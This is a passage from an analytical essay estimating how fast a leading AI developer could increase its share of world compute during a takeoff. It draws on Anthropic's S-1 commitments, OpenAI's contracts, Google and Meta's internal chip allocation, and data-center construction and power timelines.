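Anthropic had to pay about 80% of this amount regardless of use. It could avoid most of the SpaceX amount by ending that lease, which had a short notice period. The list leaves out smaller landlords such as Nscale.

Anthropic published the prospectus, known as an S-1, on October 26, but left the total blank. Reporters had to add up the parts themselves. Forlini reached $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of commitments to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chips in 2028 to 2031. (She dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. That must be a mistake, because Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to only about $105 billion then.)

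Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. The cloud figure includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, part of which is optional.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Three figures in the filing add up to a similar amount, about $832 billion: $265.6 billion of minimum purchases at the end of June, $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun, and about $245 billion that Anthropic added afterwards. However, Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's measures overlap.

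Anthropic supplied the missing total in its amendment of November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports it as $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion from the next amendment, eight days later. The later figure is the most complete count of Anthropic's signed commitments, but it apparently excludes the estimate for Google chips in 2028 to 2031, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

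### When the compute arrives

The payment schedule is more useful than the total for estimating Anthropic's compute during a takeoff. Anthropic pays for most capacity only once it is running, so the payments in a given year roughly track how much of the committed compute it will have by then.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
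| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Of the $900.9 billion, only 8% ($70.7 billion) is due in the first year, and half is due after 2030. The first-year amount is still more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the preceding twelve months. At rents of $10 million to $16 million per megawatt a year, it would pay for an average of 4.4 to 7 GW over the year. The actual capacity is probably lower, because some of the money goes to power and other infrastructure.

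After September 2027, the average annual payment rises by only two thirds, so Anthropic will need new contracts to keep growing at close to its recent pace, as Mowshowitz also expects.

Anthropic did not size these commitments for a takeoff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay its bills if demand falls short. Less than a year later, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If it does, it will have to start that period with the compute it ordered under more cautious assumptions.

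### How much the leases add to Anthropic's share

The data-center newsletter Measured AI, which Parekh cites, projects that Anthropic's capacity will rise from 1.4 GW in 2025 to 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The table below converts this into a share of world compute, on the assumption that each megawatt Anthropic adds in 2026 supports 1,210 H100e, as with Nvidia's GB200, and each megawatt it adds in 2027 supports twice as many.

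| End of year | Capacity | Million H100e | Share if world compute triples each year | Share if it grows 2.6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.2 | 7% | 7% |
| 2026 | 5 GW | 5.5 | 12% | 13% |
| 2027 | 9.5 GW | 16.4 | 11% | 15% |

Anthropic's share of world compute would rise by four to eight percentage points in two years, mostly in 2026 and partly because of the SpaceX lease. The company would get 11% to 17% of the compute added worldwide.

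The estimate of 5 GW for 2026 may be too high. Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute would pay for only 2.5 to 4 GW at long-term rents, and half of that money went to more expensive short-term compute. If Anthropic ends the year with 4 GW, its share of world compute will be about 9% or 10%.

The projection for 2027 could instead be too low. Peterson cites Broadcom's statement that Anthropic wants 5 GW of Broadcom chips in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028, and he expects a total of more than 30 GW by the end of the decade. If Anthropic added 7 GW in 2027 instead of 4.5, its share would reach 16% to 21%, which is a large gain for one company but still far from dominant.

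### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI began signing very large contracts earlier than Anthropic. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, for roughly 30 GW. That total included $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and a reported $300 billion contract with Oracle, for 4.5 GW over about five years starting in 2027. It also included plans that were not yet binding. In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. Anthropic's firm commitments for the last quarter of 2026 through 2030 come to $452 billion, so the two companies' plans were of similar size.

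Some of OpenAI's new capacity for 2026 came from a $38 billion contract it signed with Amazon in November 2025. Amazon aimed to deliver all of the contracted capacity by the end of 2026. If OpenAI's compute tripled in 2026, as its spending roughly did, OpenAI would finish the year with about 5.2 million H100e on 4.8 GW, up from 1.9 GW a year earlier. That is close to Measured AI's projection for Anthropic. If world compute also tripled, OpenAI's share would stay at 11%.

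A leader that wanted 70% of the compute added in the next year would therefore find that rivals had already reserved much of it. OpenAI and Anthropic would together take about a quarter of the compute added in 2026 on these estimates, and the hyperscalers need much of the rest for themselves and their other customers.

Suppose OpenAI sees the first signs of a takeoff in January 2027 and immediately signs leases for 70% of the compute that comes online from January 2028. If world compute keeps tripling, OpenAI's share stays at about 11% throughout 2027 and reaches half only at the end of 2028. If the leases take 18 months to start delivering instead of 12, it reaches half in mid-2029. Rivals could not respond any faster with new leases, so whichever developer had leased the most compute beforehand would keep that advantage for at least a year.

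### Getting contracted compute sooner

A leader might be able to speed up delivery of the compute it has already leased. The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports that Anthropic is pressing its partners to do this. Parekh gives the newsletter's figures for the Louisiana campus, which will have 245 megawatts of usable compute. If the campus opened a month early, Anthropic could earn at least $1.3 billion extra by using it all for inference, while renting the chips from a cloud provider would cost about $200 million a month. Anthropic could therefore afford to pay the builders hundreds of millions of dollars for each month they saved.

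Builders can save some time by using prefabricated bundles of power and cooling systems. Vertiv, which makes them, says they cut installation time in half. Anthropic leases some buildings before it commits to the chips that will go into them. If a takeoff began while such a building stood empty, Anthropic would only have to wait for the chips.

If Anthropic could open every site planned for 2027 three months early, it would have about 1.1 GW more at the end of March, or 4% to 5% of world compute. This is probably an upper limit, since the sites have different builders and would all need their chips early. The gain would be temporary unless Anthropic could keep opening later sites early.

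Delays are at least as likely. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. Anthropic has the right to cancel late tranches, which would save it money but not replace the missing compute.

### Taking over other customers' leases

A leader could pay other customers to give up their leases instead of waiting for its own to start. The Louisiana estimate implies revenue of about $64 million per megawatt per year, four to six times the rent. A bank or software company that used its reserved chips less profitably might release them for several times its rent.

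The provider would usually have to agree to the transfer, and it could ask for part of the payment or keep the chips. A lease on a data center still under construction would give the leader only a claim on future compute.

Other frontier developers would be harder to persuade as long as they earned similar revenue from their chips. That could change if the leader's better models drew their customers away. Kahn points out, for instance, that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments in its leases. A developer in that position would have a strong reason to sublet its chips, perhaps to the leader.

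At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed under its contracts over the following year. A rival with that much money could keep its chips through a takeoff of several months, even if it lost most of its revenue. A leader would have a better chance of getting compute from developers with less cash, or from companies that had reserved it for AI products that failed.

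## Reassigning chips inside one company: Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, belong to companies that own far more chips than their labs use. The parent company can reassign chips that are already running, without finding a seller or waiting for a data center to be built. If Google had given DeepMind every chip it was running at the end of 2025, DeepMind's share of world compute would have risen from about 10% to between 21% and 25%. But many of those chips were serving cloud customers under contract or supporting the advertising business that pays for them, so a gain of two to four percentage points within a year seems more realistic.

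### How Google divides its chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three main uses of a hyperscaler's chips: renting them to cloud customers, supplying the company's own AI lab, and running products such as search and advertising. Google had bought about 5 million H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up three quarters of Google's compute, and Nvidia chips made up the rest.

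Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Google had about 4 million H100e of chips running at the end of 2025, assuming the usual one-quarter delay. Its more detailed model from September has a median of 3.42 million and a 90% range of 2.6 to 4.6 million. The table divides the 3.42 million by use, based on the model's median estimate for each.

| Use of Google's running chips, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Share of world compute |
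|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's research and consumer products | 0.97 | 6.1% |
| DeepMind's models for Google Cloud's business customers | 0.60 | 3.7% |
| Other Google Cloud customers | 1.11 | 6.9% |
| Search, advertising and other Google products | 0.74 | 4.6% |

The best-documented split is between Google Cloud and the rest of the company. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Cloud in 2025, and the company expected "just over half" in 2026. It is unclear whether Google measured these shares by electric power, money or processing power.

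The split within each half is much less certain. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's Gemini models used 35% of the Cloud half, with a range of 20% to 61%. Google probably sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic used less than 1 million H100e to run inference for all its customers.

For the other half, Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 57%, based partly on spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 in an expense category that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year and used about 900,000 H100e for it. DeepMind pays less for compute because it mostly uses TPUs and doesn't have to cover a cloud company's profit margin, so it could have had at least as much research compute as OpenAI.

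SemiAnalysis estimates a higher share, with about 40% of all Google's compute going to DeepMind's training alone. That would be 80% of the half outside Cloud, leaving little for the Gemini chatbot, search and advertising combined, and it is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of the whole fleet between 32% and 67%.

### What DeepMind could gain

The size of the parent company's fleet limits *h*, the compute a lab can take over from the company's other users. Google's running fleet grew from about 1 million to 3.4 million H100e during 2025, and this increase was about 23% of the compute added worldwide. If DeepMind received the whole fleet and Google kept getting 23% of new compute, DeepMind's share of world compute would jump once and then stay between 20% and 25%.

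Even if DeepMind started with 25% of the world's compute, it would need many more chips than Google normally gets to reach half. To do so in a year, it would need about 63% of the world's new compute, compared with 70% if it started from 10%. To do so in six months, starting from 25%, it would need 84%.

Google cannot easily take back the chips that its cloud customers rent, which make up about 7% of world compute. Its customers include three rival frontier developers. Anthropic's contract runs to 2033, Meta agreed in 2025 to rent $10 billion of compute over six years, and OpenAI signed up the same year. Evicting Anthropic would also slow a competitor, but at the end of 2025 it would have gained DeepMind less than four percentage points of world compute. Anthropic then had about 650,000 H100e, excluding Amazon's Trainium chips, and rented only part of that from Google. Evicting it would also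 have given every other customer a reason to leave, and by mid-2026 those customers had signed contracts for $514 billion of services that Google had yet to deliver.

Google has more freedom with the chips behind its own products. If it gave DeepMind half of them, DeepMind's share of world compute would rise by 2.3 percentage points, to about 12%. If world compute tripled over the following year, the same chips would add only 0.8 points. Google would also risk some of the revenue that pays for new chips. Alphabet took in $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls*, and advertising is its largest business.

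Giving DeepMind new chips as they arrive would be less disruptive than reassigning existing ones. The next table assumes that Google keeps getting 23% of the compute added worldwide and that world compute triples in a year.

| What Google gives DeepMind | DeepMind's share after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Its usual 46% of new chips | 10% | 10% |
| All new chips except those for other cloud customers | 12% | 14% |
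| All new chips | 15% | 19% |
| All new chips and the whole running fleet | 22% | 22% |

The second row is probably close to what Google could do without breaking contracts, although search and advertising would have to go a year without new chips.

It is also unclear how fast Google could reassign chips in use. The machines already have power and network connections, so a few weeks might be enough to start running AI researchers on them. But the chips that serve search and advertising are probably spread over many sites, which makes them less useful for large training runs.

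Google pooled its research compute in 2023, when it merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis, who runs the combined lab, told Fortune (2026) that even Google did not have enough compute to keep two such efforts going. The merger let Google concentrate its chips on one series of models, but most of the compute it combined was already going to AI research.

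### DeepMind's first call on compute

Google was already giving DeepMind priority for compute by the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* reports on an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published on October 20. Pichai said that Google allocates compute to DeepMind's research and frontier models first, then plans for its other businesses. He described the cost to Google Cloud as "forgoing short-term revenues".

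He did not say how much revenue or compute was involved, but the available figures suggest that DeepMind was not crowding out customers on a large scale. Google expected Cloud's share of its compute to stay at about half in 2026, and Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter. Alphabet's spending on shared AI research ran at an annual rate of about $22 billion early in the year, roughly 30% above the 2025 total. Revenue and spending are only a rough guide to how chips were divided.

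Some investors wanted Google to stop competing at the frontier and rent out its TPUs at high prices. 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* describes the popular argument for this, which was that smaller models were good enough for most businesses. Pichai replied that a company at the frontier sees new capabilities earlier and that it needs the best models to build the next ones. His second reason would become much stronger if automated research began to work, and Google might then accept a larger loss of cloud revenue.

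A successful model also increases DeepMind's share by itself. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in the autumn, processed 25 trillion tokens in its first 72 hours, three times as many as Gemini 3.0 had. However, DeepMind can't use the chips that process these tokens for research unless Google turns customers away.

### Meta's shift toward frontier AI

Meta has recently tried to shift compute toward its AI lab. Early in 2025 it told investors that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems, the AI models that choose which posts and ads people see. In mid-2025, industry analysts guessed that these systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs.

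Meta then spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the head of the data company Scale AI. It also hired many researchers from competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute".

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's running chips, million H100e | 0.56 | 1.72 |
| Part used by the AI lab | 45% | 52% |
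| AI lab, including rented chips, million H100e | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Recommenders and other uses, million H100e | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| AI lab's share of world compute | 4.7% | 6.2% |

The lab's compute quadrupled, mainly because Meta bought so many chips. If the lab had kept 45% of Meta's fleet, it would have had only about 120,000 H100e less, or 0.7 points of world compute. Rented chips added another 0.6 points or so. The recommenders probably lost no chips at all, since the compute left for them more than doubled. Meta seems to have given the lab a little over half of its new chips and left the old ones where they were. (Even this small shift is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the lab's part of the fleet is 25% to 81% for 2024 and 33% to 81% for 2025.)

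Meta had good reason not to take chips from its recommenders. Its advertising business brings in more than $200 billion a year, or about $240,000 for each H100e outside the lab, while renting an H100e cost Meta about $12,000 a year at the end of 2025. The comparison overstates what Meta would lose by moving one chip, because it sold plenty of advertising before its recommenders became so large. But SemiAnalysis thinks that making them larger still earns a good return.

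If Meta gave the lab all its chips, the lab's share would rise from 6% to about 11%, roughly what OpenAI already had. Meta would need a large fraction of the world's new chips to raise the lab's share much further.

The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from July 1, 2026 that Meta was building a cloud business to sell its excess computing capacity. The plans could still change, but a week later Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported that Zuckerberg had confirmed the idea and said it made sense. So Meta's lab may not have been able to make good use of every chip Meta could have given it. Early gains from automated research would probably change that, since automated researchers can use far more compute than a human staff.

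Meta also needs chips for Muse, its new personal AI agent. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants to make Muse ten times more compute-efficient within a year. If he succeeds, Meta could serve the same number of users with a tenth of the chips and use the rest for research. But Muse might instead gain enough users to need those chips.

Shareholders have tended to reward renting and punish spending. Meta's shares rose more than 10% on the cloud report, while Alphabet's fell more than 3% in July after it raised its planned capital spending, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026). But other shareholders probably couldn't prevent a large reassignment, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and Google's founders control most of the votes at Alphabet. The companies' budgets may be a tighter limit. Meta's revenue grew 26% in the year to the third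 quarter of 2026 while its capital spending nearly doubled, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), so Meta can hardly afford to weaken its advertising for long.

### If a tenant pulls ahead

Google, Amazon and Microsoft also influence how fast OpenAI or Anthropic could grow, because they own much of the compute that both rent. If either developer gained a lead, the three companies could refuse to renew its leases, keep new chips for themselves or rent them to whoever paid most.

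Refusing to renew leases would work slowly, because contracts typically last five years, according to SemiAnalysis, and the old ones cover little capacity by current standards. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023 was about 100,000 H100e, roughly 2% of what it probably has at the end of 2026, so losing every lease from 2023 during a takeoff would barely reduce its compute. Anthropic is more exposed because it relies heavily on short-term compute, but much of that comes from SpaceX.

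Hyperscalers could do more to limit a developer's share by keeping new chips for themselves. If the five hyperscalers received 71% of new chips, matching their share of existing chips, and kept them all, a developer with 11% of world compute could capture at most 29% of additions, which would raise its share to 23% after a year. But the hyperscalers have already promised much of their new capacity to customers, which limits how much they could keep. Pichai said that a new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

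Google has the strongest reason of the three to keep its chips, because it has a frontier lab that could use them. Epoch AI judges that Amazon's and Microsoft's own labs are much less advanced and presumably use much less compute. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so each would profit if a developer that rents its chips succeeded. Amazon or Microsoft might still hold back chips if it feared becoming dependent on the leader, but there is little sign of this so far.

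In 2026 the cloud providers were mostly renting out what they could. Google leased chips from SpaceX to serve its cloud customers, and Microsoft rents compute from neoclouds for the same purpose. The host of the Pichai interview said the investor Ben Horowitz had quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that cloud compute was sold out until 2028. That is third-hand, but it fits Pichai's account of the shortage. If Jassy's reported remark is right, a leading developer that offered Amazon several times the usual rent would be bidding mainly for chips that Amazon had already promised to someone else.

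## Building data centers: Memphis in 122 days, Abilene in about two years

If the cloud providers have already promised their chips to other customers, a leader can try to build its own data centers. xAI, now part of SpaceX, had its Colossus data center in Memphis running in 122 days because it used an empty factory and brought its own generators. The builders of a campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, started on bare land and needed 16 months to get the first 100 megawatts running and about 29 months to finish. At either pace, a site begun at the start of a takeoff would give the leader less than 1% of world compute after a year. After two years, it would give about 1% at the Memphis pace and 0.2% to 0.3% at the Abilene pace.

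### The steps of a build

A builder needs land, permits and electricity. It puts up the building's shell, installs cooling and electrical equipment, then brings in racks of chips, connects them and tests the system. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database with the best records of how long this takes. The database combines satellite images with permits and company statements, and measures sites by IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other building systems add another 20% to 50%.

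The first building at Abilene is a good example of a build from nothing. Crusoe, which is building the campus, began clearing land on May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. It completed the shell in December, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. The chillers, which cool the building, were in place by late June 2025, and Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks that month. The building was fully running around September 26, with 50,000 Nvidia GB200s. So the shell took about six months, cooling and electrical work another six, and chip installation and testing three.

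Some of the work can overlap. Crusoe ordered its first ten gas turbines in December 2024 and applied for an air permit a month later, while still working on the buildings. It started six more buildings in March 2025, before either of the first two was ready. By November 2025, about 7,000 people were coming to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

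The steps inside one building are harder to overlap, because chips can't run without power and cooling, and most of that equipment needs a finished shell. Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing then.

Power often determines how fast a data center can be built, because it depends on utilities, regulators and equipment makers as well as the builder. A substation connects a site to the high-voltage grid. Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which was enough for the first two buildings. The much larger substation for the rest of the campus was still unfinished in January 2026, although Building 3 had all its cooling and power equipment by then.

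### Colossus in Memphis

xAI began work in the old Electrolux factory on April 24, 2024. Epoch AI estimates that 35 megawatts were running by August 11 and 139 megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, by September 2. That is 131 days after work began on Epoch AI's dates, close to the company's own count of 122.

The factory saved xAI the half year that Crusoe spent clearing land and putting up a shell. xAI also didn't have to wait for all of its chips, because it took some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Elon Musk's companies (Fortune, 2024). Training started within 19 days of the first rack being installed, according to *NVIDIA & xAI build supercomputer to power AI training* (Knowles, 2024).

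For power, xAI installed gas turbines next to the building instead of waiting for a large enough grid connection. It did not receive a permit for turbines until July 2025, ten months after the first 100,000 chips were running, and environmental lawyers appealed the permit.

Expanding the site took longer than opening it. xAI doubled the power to 278 megawatts by February 2025 and reached 340 megawatts in July, fifteen months after work began. It then had to replace its first cooling system, removing air-cooled chillers and adding cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that usable compute fell by about a quarter for some weeks in the fall of 2025 during this work. A developer in a hurry would probably accept that temporary loss. The site was back at full capacity well before Anthropic leased it.

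xAI used the same approach for Colossus 2. It bought a Memphis warehouse of a million square feet in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, and had about 200 megawatts running six months later. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives only 91 days for this first cluster of 110,000 GB200s, and 64 days for a second cluster of similar size.

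SpaceX does not give the dates it started counting from. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, land clearing next to the warehouse began on February 28, 2025, and the first cluster was running by October 19, more than seven months later. The second cluster followed in April 2026. SpaceX probably started counting once a building was ready for equipment. Its figures help estimate how fast a developer could fill a prepared building, but the longer times measured from land clearing are a better guide to lead time.

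SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt about three months after its first 200 megawatts, but it took about nine months. By the end of November 2026, it was the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knew of, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.48 million H100 equivalents.

### Abilene

Crusoe originally expected to power up the first two Abilene buildings in the first half of 2025 and to finish all eight by mid-2026, for a total of 1.2 GW including cooling (Data Center Dynamics, *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus*). The first building was running in September 2025 and the second in December, so the opening phase was three to six months late.

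Oracle said on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to OpenAI, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1. That would bring the campus to 824 megawatts of IT power, or roughly the planned 1.2 gigawatts of total power, 29 months after land clearing began.

The November date is less certain than the September one. Epoch AI estimated it by comparing satellite images of Building 8 with earlier images of Building 3 and assuming that both would take equally long to finish. A building can look complete from above well before it is running. In April 2026, Epoch AI halved its estimate for the campus, from 0.6 GW to 0.3 GW, after Oracle gave a lower figure.

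The table compares the three sites. The last column again assumes that world compute triples each year.

| Site | Months since work began | IT power | Million H100e | Share of world compute at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 4 | 139 MW | 0.10 | 2.7% |
| Colossus 1 | 15 | 340 MW | 0.28 | 2.8% |
| Colossus 2 | 8 | 239 MW | 0.28 | 2.2% |
| Colossus 2 | 13 | 490 MW | 0.56 | 2.6% |
| Colossus 2 | 16 | 946 MW | 1.11 | 4.2% |
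| Colossus 2 | 21 | 1,246 MW | 1.48 | 3.4% |
| Abilene | 16 | 103 MW | 0.13 | 1.1% |
| Abilene | 24 | 412 MW | 0.51 | 2.1% |
| Abilene | 29 | 824 MW | 1.02 | 2.5% |

Colossus 2 had almost fifteen times as much compute in November 2026 as Colossus 1 had in September 2024, but its share of world compute was only slightly larger, because the total had grown almost as fast.

### How typical these builds are

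Memphis, at 122 days, is an outlier. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that construction times in Epoch AI's database of gigawatt-scale sites ranged from just over a year to about 3.6 years. In its filing, SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. Crusoe took 16 months at Abilene, which is fairly quick by that standard.

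Building one campus doesn't guarantee that the next will be faster. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent site, also with Crusoe. In Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, land clearing begins in November 2025 and the first building is due in September 2027. That is more than 22 months, compared with 16 months for the first building on the original campus.

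Five of OpenAI's other large sites, with 1.2 to 2.2 GW each, are due at the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. In April 2026, three of them were still at the foundation stage.

All these dates are approximate because high-resolution satellite images are infrequent and companies define "operational" differently. Some count from the day a site first draws power and others from the day its chips are running. Epoch AI also infers power from the size of the cooling equipment, and its estimates sometimes differ from other evidence by a factor of up to 1.5.

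### Do bigger projects take longer?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of lead time, because larger projects depend on things that take longer to build. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but it needs a new building for hundreds of thousands, and new power plants and chip factories at still larger scales.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
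|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Investment rises ten-thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, and lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment.

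Epoch AI combined this with an argument about investors. Nobody knows how well a thousandfold increase in compute would pay, so investors would rather increase it in roughly tenfold steps and check the returns after each. If each step takes longer than the last, they have to wait longer before deciding on the next. Epoch AI therefore expected growth to slow. At the growth rate of the time, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

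Epoch AI had doubts about the estimate. Colossus had taken 122 days when a project of that size would normally take about two years. Developers could apply for permits before they had the money, and better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before its release. The effect might be only half as large as estimated. (Here the essay gives four months instead of eight for each tenfold increase, although its headline estimate is a year.)

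The 2026 builds give the estimate mixed support. Abilene cost about $31 billion and took 29 months, as the table would predict. Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion after less than 16 months, which is much faster than the table would predict. The first stage of Colossus 1 cost $5.3 billion and took four months, so xAI needed about a year more for a project seven times as expensive. But the whole of Colossus 1 cost $13 billion and took 15 months, so comparing it with Colossus 2 shows almost no effect of size.

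Data from SynMax, which sells satellite-based forecasts, are also evidence against a large effect of campus size on build time. It finds that very large campuses now take no longer to build than midsize ones, and sometimes less time, thanks to prefabricated power equipment and concrete parts. But SynMax counts time only from the start of construction, so its figures exclude any extra wait for permits or grid connections.

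The predicted slowdown had not arrived by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Epoch AI's essay. Investors evidently did not wait for one site to pay off before funding the next. Some sites are ahead of the essay's dates. The essay gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion campus, but Epoch AI now projects that the campus will reach 1.6 GW in 2028.

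In a takeoff, investors might need even less persuading, since early results from automated research would be a strong reason to spend. But they would still have to wait for buildings and power plants. Chip factories take even longer to build, and the next section covers chip supply.

### Waiting for power

Texas has more of the large AI sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state. By August 2026, its grid operator, ERCOT, faced an estimated 474 GW of connection requests (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). All 99 sites in the database can draw about 20 GW in total. Developers clearly won't build most of the projects in the queue, but ERCOT still has to work out which requests are serious.

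On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-center connections to the Texas grid pending an audit. The energy research firm BNEF estimated that this could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT, the grid operator, aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). A four-month delay is small for a two-year project but would take up much of a short takeoff.

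Developers can avoid the queue by generating their own electricity. At least three of OpenAI's seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants. But large turbines also have a long wait. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A leader that ordered a large turbine at the start of a takeoff in 2027 would probably get it years too late.

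Smaller turbines can arrive sooner. Crusoe ordered its first ten for Abilene in December 2024. Five were in place by September 2025, and in January 2026 it finished a 360-megawatt plant, 13 months after the first order. Buyers may wait longer now because so many want the same machines. A leading developer might buy another company's place in the queue, as Anthropic has done with generators.

xAI uses mobile turbines, which come on trailers. For Colossus 2 it put them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The gas plant can now supply 1.2 GW, and two of xAI's three data centers in the area run on it without any grid connection, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. SpaceX plans to spend another $2.8 billion on turbines over three years, $2 billion of it on mobile ones, as The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions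 in AI losses* reports.

In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it needed no air permits for its turbines because they were mobile and would stay less than a year. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed turbines without permits from August to December 2025. There were at least 27 by then, with a capacity of 495 megawatts. On October 30, a federal judge let the case go ahead and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

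The possible fines are small compared with the value of the compute. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines would total about $3.4 million a day. Anthropic's rent for SpaceX's compute comes to about $100 million a day once all of it arrives. An order to shut down the turbines would do far more damage than the fines, and SpaceX warns investors about that risk. But more than a year after the first turbines were installed, the court had only decided that the case could proceed, so a takeoff could end before such a lawsuit is resolved.

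Local governments can block a site before construction starts. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has one of its smaller sites, has banned future data centers. The Memphis city council voted 7–5 on October 6, 2026 to postpone for the second time its decision on a 12-month moratorium, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. A leader looking for a new site would have to choose a place where officials supported the project, and it might not have time to try a second one.

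### Could AI speed up construction?

In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI mentions that robots could speed up construction and that AI could improve project designs, but calls both ideas very speculative. There is little direct evidence, so the best we can do is look at how long each stage of a project takes.

AI could probably produce a good design and a full set of permit applications within days. Faster design wouldn't save much time on a campus like Abilene, where Crusoe repeats a 103-megawatt building eight times. Permits depend more on officials than on paperwork. Mississippi's regulator let xAI go ahead without permits, while the governor of Texas stopped projects that had been waiting for months. A supportive government could therefore save the leading developer more time than any software could.

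Grid operators could use AI to study connection requests faster, since much of that work is calculation, but someone would still have to build the substations and power lines. AI might also find spare capacity on the existing grid, for example at places where a data center could connect quickly if it agreed to run on batteries during peak demand.

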